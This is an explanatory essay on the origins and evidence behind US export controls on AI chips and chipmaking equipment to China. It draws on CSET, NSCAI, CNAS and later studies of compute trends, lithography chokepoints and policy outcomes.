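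Production starts with the wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips. Each generation of manufacturing, or "node", is named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means smaller transistors. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, a news report on the model, gives estimated 2020 foundry prices for four nodes. The hypothetical product is a large AI chip of about 600 square millimetres, roughly the size of a top Nvidia graphics processor of the time. The table adds the number of usable chips per wafer, calculated by dividing the wafer price by the chip price.

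| Node | Mass production began | Price per wafer | Chips per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | 22 | $274 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | 71 | $238 |

Smaller transistors take up less silicon, so more chips fit on each wafer. The model evidently compares chips of similar capability rather than the same size. A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer but yields about six times as many chips, so each chip is 28 percent cheaper. But the price per chip rises slightly from 7 nm to 5 nm.

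A saving of 28 percent would hardly justify an export control, but Khan and Mann found a larger one in electricity costs, because older chips have bigger, slower transistors that use more power for the same work. CSET estimated that, over a typical life of three years, state-of-the-art chips are "at least 10 times" more cost-effective than similar chips made with old technology. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a guide from the AI Now Institute, cites a higher estimate from CSET's full report, that the newest AI chips are 33 times more cost-effective than chips several generations old, known as "trailing node" chips. A training run that costs $10 million on the newest chips would cost at least $100 million on old ones by the lower ratio, and $330 million by the higher.

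Chip design adds a separate advantage. CSET estimated that AI chips were 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training than general-purpose processors, and that state-of-the-art AI chips were 100 to 10,000 times more cost-effective than old general-purpose ones. Khan and Mann concluded that developing cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips was "virtually impossible".

The gap is much smaller when the older chips are only slightly out of date. CSET defined "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm or smaller, which includes every row of the table, so the tenfold gap is between those chips and older ones. *AI and Compute*, a later CSET paper (Lohn and Musser, 2022), found that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5 percent more standard calculations per dollar than its V100 of 2017, although Nvidia had also made training two or three times faster by using less precise arithmetic.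 The disadvantage grows if a country has to keep using the same generation of chips while others advance. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016. This supports using a fixed limit, like the one in the October 2022 controls.

The figure of 33 also depends on several assumptions. *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, Buteau's blog summary of a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, lists the chip's design, how much of the time it is busy, the price of electricity and the building's overheads. A government could reduce the penalty by subsidising electricity, or could simply pay it. China could afford $100 million for an important model, but it would have much more trouble finding ten times the cost of a model that already cost billions. The case for chip controls therefore gets stronger as the biggest training runs get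 bigger.

### The evidence on growing compute

When Khan, Mann and Buchanan were writing, the main evidence on the growth of training runs came from OpenAI. In May 2018 its researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much compute had gone into the best-known AI systems. Before 2012 the amount doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power at roughly that rate. From 2012 to 2018 it doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold. Moore's law alone would have produced an eightfold increase. Developers made up the difference mostly by buying more chips to run in parallel and using chips specialised for AI.

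GPT-3 seemed to confirm the trend in 2020. Lohn and Musser put its training compute at 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second. A standard laptop would need several thousand years to train GPT-3. The training probably cost about $4.6 million. CSET estimated that DeepMind had spent between $5 million and $100 million on training each of its leading systems, and that computing made up nearly 30 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that this share has since grown to between 54 and 62 percent at the leading companies.

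Algorithms had improved much more slowly over the same period. By 2018, a developer could match AlexNet, the image recognition system that had started the boom in 2012, with one twenty-fifth of the calculations. Lohn and Musser concluded that compute had generally been the larger factor in improving the best models. However, this 25-fold gain is not directly comparable to the 300,000-fold growth in compute, because it measures savings on one fixed task, while the growth in compute came from training ever more ambitious systems. Neither figure measures how much better the systems became.

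OpenAI's trend also covered only the systems that used the most computing power. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips, probably for tens of thousands of dollars. The best image classifier of 2021 needed 512 such chips for two days. This is a problem for the official case for the controls, because BIS justified them partly by China's surveillance of its citizens, and image recognition is a large part of surveillance. Cutting off advanced chips does most to hold back very large general-purpose systems, which in 2020 were still mainly research projects and were also the systems that people worried about AI catastrophe feared most.

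### CSET's warning that the growth could not last

In January 2022, nine months before the controls, CSET published a paper by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser that questioned this trend. Lohn's work at RAND had received the small Open Philanthropy grant of 2020. The two asked what would happen if the computing power used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months.

They began with the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days to train, at a cost of more than $450 million. By October 2022 a single model would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory. By May 2023 it would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, and by June 2026 more than the whole output of the US economy. Even if the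 amount of compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, that last point would only be delayed until May 2027.

Lohn and Musser saw two further limits. The first was the supply of chips. By the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would need every AI processor in every cloud data centre for three years. The second was communication between chips. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so engineers split them over hundreds, and the chips spend more and more time passing results to each other. They suggested that the slowdown might already have begun, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date.

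Lohn and Musser advised the government to put talent first. Skilled people develop better algorithms and better ways of connecting chips, so the two wanted more AI education and more visas for foreign researchers, and warned against "simply outspending rivals on computing power". In 2019, Toner had also argued for easier immigration. The triad has no separate place for people, which makes them easy to overlook. Lohn and Musser were writing about how America should support its own research, and did not discuss export controls.

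They were right that the trend would break. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, much slower than the earlier 3.4 months. The largest in March 2025, Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion. On the old trend, a single training run would have cost more than that before the middle of 2023. But compute kept growing, and a $7 billion machine is still far beyond the budgets of most companies and universities. This slower growth is enough to support Khan and Mann's argument. When the leader's machine costs billions, a developer whose chips are ten times less cost-effective has a serious problem, whether the leader's spending doubles every four months or every year.

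CSET continued to question the importance of compute after the controls came out. In April 2023 it published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Musser and four colleagues. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* cited the survey to dispute the "predominant narrative" that compute was the key bottleneck and so a convenient lever for policymakers. But few AI researchers train the largest models, so such a survey is better evidence about the field as a whole than about the frontier.

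### Compute against better algorithms

The newest evidence challenges the triad argument more directly than a slowdown in compute would. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $460,000 in three years. Lohn and Musser had cited a 25-fold gain over six years. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different tasks, but it suggests that algorithms matter far more than CSET's researchers could have known in 2020.

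Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was one of the experts who commented on Lohn and Musser's draft. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that recent gains in what models can do have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, at most about 320 times as many as GPT-3 required. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months for six years, it would have grown by a factor of more than two million.

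The Chinese company DeepSeek became the best-known example of better methods making up for weaker chips when it released its models in early 2025. It trained them on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to sell legally in China. The H800 passed data to other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere. According to an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), DeepSeek's engineers dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing this traffic. They had to write instructions at a lower level than Nvidia's usual programming tools allow.

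DeepSeek's success only partly supports critics of the controls, who took it as proof that clever engineers can do without the best chips. Its engineers gave up about 15 percent of each chip's processing units to get round the restriction, but the chip was still a modern Nvidia product. The success is therefore better evidence that the early rules let good chips through than that compute doesn't matter. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have together undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Even so, one alternative it suggests is limiting the compute available for training powerful AI.

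Defenders of the controls can reply that better algorithms also raise the value of each chip. Researchers often combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

CNAS (2024) projected training runs with a thousand times the physical compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and about a million times the effective compute, counting better algorithms. Because the two factors multiply, a better algorithm gives the largest gain to whoever has the most chips. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have six times as much compute as China in 2027. If both countries then adopted a method that made training six times more efficient, America would go from 6 units of effective compute to 36, and China from 1 to 6. The ratio between them would stay the same, but each chip that China failed to get would deprive it of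 six times as much effective compute as before.

At the rate of algorithmic progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, China would reach the level where America started in one year, even if it got no more chips. If America had a twelvefold lead in computing power, which Rhodium thinks stricter controls could produce, this would take about 17 months. The value of the controls therefore depends on their purpose. Better algorithms leave America's advantage intact if it needs to stay ahead of China, for example in a contest between cyber attackers and defenders. But if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of China's hands, the controls only delay China by a year or two. CNAS made this last point itself, noting that better algorithms and hardware quickly reduce the cost of training models as good as earlier ones.

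A lead in compute may also be worth less than its size suggests. In one example from CSET, raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 percent. A Chinese developer who spent $100 million on chips that were ten times less cost-effective would therefore be about 10 percentage points behind an American who spent the same. That gap could matter a great deal in a close race, but the Chinese developer would be far from shut out of AI.

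The defenders' reply assumes that both countries get the new algorithms, as the triad argument says they will. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020, when researchers published most of their results. The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. If those methods stay secret, America gets a second advantage that doesn't depend on chip controls. But if Chinese engineers find better methods first because a shortage of chips forces them to, the controls could reduce the American lead.

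Kaplan's article also gives the defenders some support. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have recently contributed more to progress. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so withholding chips from a country should also slow its progress on algorithms. This strengthens the original argument, which treated the ingredients of the triad as separate, but nobody has measured how large the effect is on Chinese laboratories.

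In July 2025 CNAS (2025) still expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if technical trends and the controls held. David Feith, in *AI American Dream*, published by the Hudson Institute, calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" in AI but warns that the advantage will last only if American and allied policy preserves it. In 2020 Buchanan also worried that export controls might have "diminishing marginal returns", because Chinese chipmakers would grow faster without Western competition. He suggested that the most promising approach might be to restrict the machines that make the chips, since China was less likely to be able to develop those on its own.

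## Which chokepoints did CSET find, and what did it propose?

Buchanan's colleagues at CSET had also settled on the machines after studying export controls since the centre's first weeks. CSET wrote to the Commerce Department on 10 January 2019, seven weeks before the centre's public launch, while the department was reviewing its controls on emerging technologies. In the letter, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), CSET described an "ongoing project" on AI exports and warned of "substantial risks to national and global security" if democracies lost their lead.

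Over the next three years, CSET's researchers worked out a two-part policy. The United States and its allies would refuse to sell China the machines for making advanced chips, but would keep selling it the chips, except to the Chinese army and other buyers they considered dangerous. China would then depend on imported chips, and the exporting countries could cut off anyone who misused them.

### The supply chain, stage by stage

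*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) estimates how much value each stage of chip production adds and which countries' companies control that stage. Its figures are for 2019 and assign companies to countries by headquarters, so Intel's factory in Ireland counts as American.

| Stage | Share of value | US | Japan | Europe | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
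| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |
| Licensed design blocks | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 43% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Silicon wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 56% | 14% | 10% | 16% | 4% |
| Machines for chip factories | 14.9% | 44% | 29% | 23% | 2% | under 1% | 1% |
| Chip factories | 38.4% | 33% | 10% | 8% | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| Assembly and testing | 9.6% | 28% | 7% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 14% |

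American firms contributed 39 percent of the total value, firms from allied countries and Taiwan 53 percent, and Chinese firms 6 percent.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) listed what makes a chokepoint robust. The item should be expensive, and it should be a physical thing that is hard to steal or copy. Making it should take know-how that nobody has fully written down, and the economics of the business should support only a few suppliers. A foreign monopoly is not enough by itself. For example, only American companies make the laser systems that mark wafers with identifying codes, but the systems are so simple that China could readily build its own.

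Design software does badly on the first of these tests, even though it had the most lopsided market. Only American firms sold software that could design a whole advanced chip, and China's design software industry employed about 300 engineers, against more than 5,000 at Synopsys alone. (CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* gives the three largest suppliers a combined share of 70 percent, compared with 77 percent in Khan's figures.) However, software is easy to pirate, and a customer who already has a copy can keep using it. Khan therefore treated controls on Chinese chip designers' software as a fallback.

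Materials gave each side some power over the other. Chinese suppliers could not provide the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Factories continually use up photoresists, so a ban would soon hurt even China's existing factories. But China mined or refined more of the raw materials than any other country, including 95.7 percent of the world's low-grade gallium. Khan expected that China might retaliate by restricting exports of these materials, though he rated the gallium risk as only moderate because nearly all chips use silicon. He also noted that China's share of rare earth production fell from 97 to 71 percent in the eight years after it briefly curbed exports in 2010.

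Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel operated leading-edge factories. China's best chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), made small numbers of 14 nm chips, three generations behind. China was spending heavily to catch up. But 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies went to factories and only 8 percent to equipment and materials, so the new factories would have to use foreign machines.

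### Why lithography stood out

Lithography machines can print finer patterns with shorter-wavelength light. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The next best are immersion machines, which use 193 nm light and sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Only ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon make immersion machines. Factories needed EUV machines to mass-produce 5 nm chips, and either EUV or immersion machines to mass-produce chips from 28 nm down to 7 nm.

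CSET called these machines China's top chokepoint. An EUV machine has 100,000 parts and 2 kilometres of hosing. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, put the price at $116 million and noted that even ASML, with the world's most experienced engineers, could build only a few dozen a year and had a long backlog. The only serious Chinese competitor, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had a machine for 90 nm chips, but no Chinese factory used it for mass production.

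Lithography also suits export controls. Each type of machine serves a known range of chip generations, whereas many other tools work across generations, so officials can ban the machines for advanced chips and still allow trade in machines for older chips. A factory that can't get the lithography machine also has no reason to buy the rest of the production line.

Washington had a problem because no American company makes either type. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had stopped ASML from sending an EUV machine to China in 2019, but immersion machines were still not controlled. Khan therefore prepared a second option, controls on tools from American and Japanese firms, in case the Dutch refused to go further. The main candidates were atomic layer etching machines, which carve the smallest features; advanced ion implanters, which embed atoms in the silicon to change how it conducts;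 and instruments that inspect wafers for faults.

Losing American suppliers had already stopped one Chinese factory. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) describes how BIS put the memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was installing its machines. Engineers from Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, left the day of the listing, and those from two other American suppliers and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. ASML may have left because its machines were of little use without the American ones.

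The second option would probably not have worked for as long, since China's toolmakers were strongest outside lithography. TSMC used etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC on its 7 nm and 5 nm lines, and the US had dropped etching machines from its control list in 2016 because China had become competitive. Khan thought the best course, if every country would agree, was to restrict lithography and the other tools together. The US would then give up some of its own sales while asking the Dutch and Japanese to do the same, and China would have to develop its own versions of all these tools at once.

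US policy at the time did not resemble these proposals. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, and licensing officers approved most applications. The control list did not cover graphics processors such as Nvidia's.

### The proposals, from 2020 to 2022

In a February 2020 paper, Flynn considered everything the government might restrict and rejected most of the options. Like Toner, he thought broad controls on AI software would backfire. Existing rules covered military data and specialised surveillance programs. He favoured strict controls on chipmaking equipment and insisted that they come before any broad controls on chips.

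Flynn based this order on what followed the 2015 ban on selling Intel processors to China's supercomputer centres. Besides the purchases through shell companies, China designed its own processor for TaihuLight, which was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. The ban had given Chinese chip designers experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel. Flynn suspected that they had relied on imported machines to manufacture the processor. If so, a ban on those machines might have prevented the chip ban from helping to build up a competitor.

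In the same month, *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) set out ten ways for democracies to cooperate on AI. Tarun Chhabra, one of its five authors, joined the White House staff a year later. The third initiative, "Exploit hardware chokepoints", called for allied export controls that would make China more likely to stay dependent on imported AI chips. The paper named Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands as the best partners. Chips were a small part of the plan, and most of the other initiatives concerned areas such as shared data, joint research and safety standards.

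Khan and Flynn developed the idea in an April 2020 paper, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which CSET published with Brookings. The title is a fair summary of the policy.

*Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, a short CSET brief from September 2020, proposed that the Netherlands and Japan join the US in barring exports of advanced machines to China. It also proposed that South Korea and Taiwan help keep advanced chips from the Chinese government and from anyone using them for military purposes or human rights abuses, though it warned that Taiwan might be reluctant. Matheny presented CSET's case to a House committee that month, and Khan testified to the Senate in March 2021.

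Khan's January 2021 paper was the most complete version of the proposals, with eight options and a chart for choosing between them. It advised the government to try first to stop China from building advanced chip factories and, if that failed, to slow down Chinese chip designers. The government should control the chips themselves only if one of these measures worked and China still had to import chips. Khan also wanted a "presumption of denial" for machines going to Chinese-owned factories, because officials who judged applications case by case nearly always approved them. Factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies could be exempt. He also suggested vetting big purchases of cloud computing, since a Chinese customer could otherwise rent the chips it was not allowed to buy.

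One page of that paper raises a concern similar to those of CSET's main donor. Khan proposed that exporters report who was buying advanced AI chips and how many, so that governments could cut off anyone developing AI "unsafely or unethically" in a way that might set off "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". This would have used China's dependence to influence how carefully it built AI, which is a different aim from staying ahead, though Khan also listed military uses as a reason for cutting buyers off.

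In 2022 CSET published two more studies on weaknesses in the plan. *Preserving the Chokepoints* examined whether controls would drive American toolmakers abroad. Applied Materials already did half its manufacturing in Singapore, and ordinary American controls often don't reach machines shipped from foreign plants. CSET advised the government to avoid acting alone and instead set up a new group of allied countries. *Silicon Twist*, published in June, studied the Chinese military's purchasing records and found that American companies had designed most of the AI chips that army units ordered.

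### Dependence or denial

CSET's main papers argued for a policy of dependence, under which the US and its allies would withhold chipmaking machines from China but keep selling chips to ordinary customers there. A policy of denial would also withhold advanced chips from everyone in China. The two are easy to confuse because both restrict sales to China and treat chips as a source of power.

| Text | Machines | Chips | Which buyers lose access to chips |
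|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn, February 2020 | Strict controls, as a priority | Keep selling | Particular dangerous users and uses |
| Imbrie and colleagues, February 2020 | Allied controls on chokepoints | Keep China reliant on imports | Not set out in the initiative |
| CSET, September 2020 | Bar advanced machines | Targeted controls | The Chinese government, and users linked to military applications or human rights abuses |
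| Khan, January 2021 | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Permit "peaceful, commercial uses" | The state, supercomputing bodies, human rights violators and partners of the army |

A policy of dependence would still be harsh. Khan expected China's advanced factories to "freeze in place or even shrink", and thought even temporary controls could set the industry back for a long time. But he suggested that if China gave up its chip subsidies, the US could offer milder controls, limited to a few core technologies such as lithography.

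Khan gave commercial reasons for keeping the chip trade open. Chinese companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year the Chinese government spent on subsidies. Those purchases helped pay for the next generation of American chips. Khan warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the industry.

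Selling chips also has a strategic benefit, since a country can threaten to stop only while it is selling them. Later critics made a similar point about bargaining power. Denying China chips makes sense if the aim is to limit how much compute it has, but keeping it dependent is better suited to influencing what it does with that compute.

The dependence strategy, however, works only if the government can tell military buyers from civilian ones, and the shell companies that bought Intel's processors suggest that it can't do so reliably. If it can't, it has to either allow all sales or block them all. Khan proposed reporting and inspection, but he did not show that these would work against a state that wanted to hide the buyer. This is the weakest part of CSET's case, and the October 2022 controls departed from it on this point.

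### How the forecasts turned out

CSET predicted that toolmakers would lose money for a while and then recover, and that China would take many years to replace the machines. Both predictions can be checked against later events.

Khan reasoned that the world needs a certain number of chips wherever they come from. If China could not build a factory, somebody in another country would build it and buy the same machines. He allowed two years for this to happen and estimated the profit that American, Japanese and Dutch firms would lose in the meantime:

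$13.2 billion of yearly Chinese spending × 94% market share × 45% gross margin × 2 years ≈ $11.2 billion.

That is the cost of cutting off every Chinese factory. Narrower controls would cost less but would leave China with better chips.

| Controls on machines for | Cost of the best chips left to China, compared with 5 nm chips | Lost gross margin over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times as much | $8.2 billion |
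| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $920 million |
| 5 nm and below | Less than twice | Minimal |

Khan considered 28 nm or 16 nm the most sustainable limit.

ASML's sales to China rose instead of falling. In Khan's paper, China accounts for 15 percent of the company's revenue. By 2024 it accounted for more than a third, or nearly $12 billion, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Fedasiuk, who also co-wrote *Agile Alliances*, and Torres explain that the Netherlands did not extend its controls to more immersion machines until September 2024, which gave Chinese firms two years to stock up. The forecast of a temporary loss was therefore wrong for ASML, but Khan had assumed that the allies would restrict immersion machines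 from the start. Nobody has yet tested his argument that new factories elsewhere would make up for lost Chinese sales.

The prediction about Chinese technology has held up better. CSET expected China to need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine, if it ever succeeded. That decade runs until about 2031, and Fedasiuk and Torres still say ASML has no equal. SMEE's immersion machine for 28 nm chips, which the company had promised for 2021 or 2022, was late. Khan and his colleagues had warned that a factory-ready machine can take years to follow a working prototype.

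SMIC made progress without any of these inventions. In 2022 it sold 7 nm chips made by exposing the same layer several times with immersion machines, a technique called multi-patterning. This was consistent with Khan's earlier claim that China could get as far as 7 nm without EUV, but SMIC is now developing a 5 nm process by the same method. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work, though a government-backed company may accept that.

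Their figures for the machines are striking. They estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 suitable immersion machines in 2024, each able to make 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7 nm wafer needs more than 80 lithography steps, and multi-patterning adds half as much machine time again, or even doubles it. At 160 exposures per wafer, those 90 machines could process

90 × 2.4 million ÷ 160 = 1.35 million wafers a year.

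Huawei wants 1.6 million AI processor dies in 2026. Even if each wafer yielded only a dozen working dies, Huawei would need about 130,000 wafers, a tenth of that capacity. The machines stop for repairs and also make phone chips, but the margin is so wide that lithography probably isn't limiting Huawei at present. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and packaging as the other bottlenecks, and put China's output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led industry.

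They recommend a presumption of denial for advanced lithography machines going anywhere in China, limits based on what a machine can do, and an end to ASML's servicing of machines already there. In 2021, Khan had asked for controls on immersion machines and on the technical data foreign firms need to repair equipment in Chinese factories. The loophole of 2026 exists largely because governments were slow to take this part of CSET's advice.

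### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

CSIS argued in November 2024 that the controls were helping the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. Its report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), describes Chinese factories replacing American tools with Chinese ones, or with tools from other countries whose governments had not imposed the same limits. China is the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, so when American firms lose sales there, they have less to spend on research and their Chinese competitors have more. CSIS concluded that the US should limit further controls of its own and give allies more reason to join in.

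CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* had warned that the foreign direct product rule works in the short run but gives companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. China's early chip subsidies are also consistent with the CSIS argument. Only 8 percent of the money went to equipment and materials, which suggests that the government did not yet regard them as urgent.

Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided to make its own chips long before 2022. CNAS (2026) cites Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan, and the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has spent on chips since. CSIS also published research on this side of the debate. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says that people argue about the subject without data or knowledge of earlier Chinese policy, and compares the finances and market shares of toolmakers in China, the US, Japan and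 the Netherlands.

The reply shows that China would have tried anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard. A better defence is that Chinese toolmakers can win many customers without being able to make the most important machines. They have gained ground in etching and cleaning, where they were already competitive in 2019. Those sales raise their market share but don't give SMIC an EUV machine. The research group IAPS takes this view in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, judging that the controls have "significantly set back" China's production of AI chips. The controls may have delayed China's chip production by several years and also given its toolmakers their best customers.

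How long the advantage lasts depends partly on the allies. The US, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023, and an interview in War on the Rocks calls their joint controls a political success and a "significant milestone" for peacetime. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more pessimistic. It compares the controls with CoCom, the system Western countries used to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of restricted technologies kept growing, which made it harder to enforce, and the allies quarrelled over it. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies, and China is better at obtaining restricted technology than the Soviet Union was.

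Khan drew the opposite lesson from the same history, concluding that the controls could have worked if governments had enforced them. He cited a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet Union had bought more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 factories. The agency thought that without Western technology, the Soviet lag in chips would have grown from eight or nine years by another decade. In November 2025 Congress held a hearing on loopholes in the current controls. There, McGuire (2025), who had helped develop export control policy at the White House, used *Protecting the Foundation* to call for stronger controls on chipmaking equipment.

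If diplomacy failed, Fedasiuk and Torres would extend the foreign direct product rule to Dutch machines that contain American parts. Washington could do this because ASML gets the light sources for its machines from Cymer, a company in California. Extending the rule would also give ASML a strong reason to look for another supplier, and a Japanese firm, Gigaphoton, already makes advanced light sources.

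## What did CNAS, RAND and the National Security Commission on AI add?

Like CSET, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and CNAS wanted the Dutch and Japanese to help keep chipmaking machines from China. NSCAI, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, recommended this in November 2019, three months before Flynn's paper, and CNAS did the same in December. Their reports strengthened the case for the equipment half of the October 2022 controls, but neither proposed banning sales of AI chips to China as a whole. RAND contributed very little until the controls were in force.

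### The commission's first report

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018 through the annual defence act, which also contained the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the chip controls. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Matheny was one of the other 13 members and ran CSET at the same time. The commission ran on public money, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for its reports, which are part of the published case for controls.

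The commission published its interim report on 4 November 2019. Abdelhady (2020), in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*, quotes the commission's reasoning. It argued that AI runs on chips, so countries with the best chips will have the best AI. As demand for chips rises, so does demand for the machines that make them, and about 90 percent of that industry is in the US, Japan and the Netherlands. Controls on the machines could therefore keep American and allied firms dominant in chips, and as a result in AI. Abdelhady, a lawyer, called this an indirect approach to controlling AI.

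The commission admitted that controls could hurt American chip companies and proposed more government spending on research to make up for it. Abdelhady pointed out that the commission did not say whether any of the money should go to the allies, whose toolmakers would also lose sales, and the Dutch later made the same complaint.

Matheny belonged to both CSET and the commission, and CSET had been working on AI exports since January 2019, so the idea may have passed from either one to the other. It may also have come from the US government, which in 2019 pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from sending its most advanced machine to China.

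The interim report also suggested talks between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety, starting with the areas where AI posed "unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control". This proposal was much closer to the worries of CSET's main donor. The commissioners evidently thought the US could hold such talks while denying China chipmaking machines. Danzig had also argued for working with opponents on accidents, but he had not combined this with a plan to hold back their chip industry.

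### Two generations ahead

The commission's best-known sentence about chips, in the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, advises the US to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in the most advanced microelectronics. The commission approved the report, which is about 750 pages long, at a public meeting on 1 March 2021. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) describes the vote.

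Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, from May 2023, quotes this advice but misattributes it to the 2019 report. It uses the quotation to argue that Congress was hearing the case for something like the October 2022 controls three years before they came out. The quoted sentence actually appeared 19 months before the controls. The error weakens Jacobin's argument only a little, because the commission had recommended equipment controls in 2019.

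A bigger problem is that staying two generations ahead was the old policy. According to a Reuters story published in The Financial Express as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, American regulators had long followed this practice and the commission wanted to make it official. Sullivan dropped the approach in September 2022. Jacobin was therefore quoting the policy that the controls replaced, although the words "at least" allowed for a bigger lead.

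The sentence also comes from a passage about building chip factories in America. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant 110 miles from China produced the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. They wanted the government to spend perhaps $35 billion on factories at home. The commission set out export controls, a second way of keeping the lead, in a separate chapter.

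That chapter is much closer to the October 2022 controls. NSCAI's official summary, *Technology Protection*, says that export controls should be used to "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" in sensitive technologies, as well as to keep particular items from them. Trying to slow a rival's whole industry goes further than trying to stay two generations ahead, which can let the rival advance at the same speed. It already moves towards Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead.

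### Machines and chips in the commission's plan

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed that the US, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt "presumptive denial" for licences to export EUV and immersion lithography machines to China. It wanted the same policy for specialised EUV parts, such as mirrors and light sources. The commission expected this to make it difficult for China to develop cutting-edge factories, and to damage its older advanced factories by making repairs harder. If the allies refused or the controls failed, the US could consider controlling other machines, such as atomic layer etching tools.

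These proposals closely resemble Khan's CSET paper of two months earlier, which picked the same machines and allies and had etching tools as a second option. Matheny sat on the commission, so it probably drew on CSET's research. If it did, the two reports should not count as independent judgements. But the commission gave the plan a bipartisan endorsement from 15 people, including Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, which a government would find easier to cite than a think tank paper.

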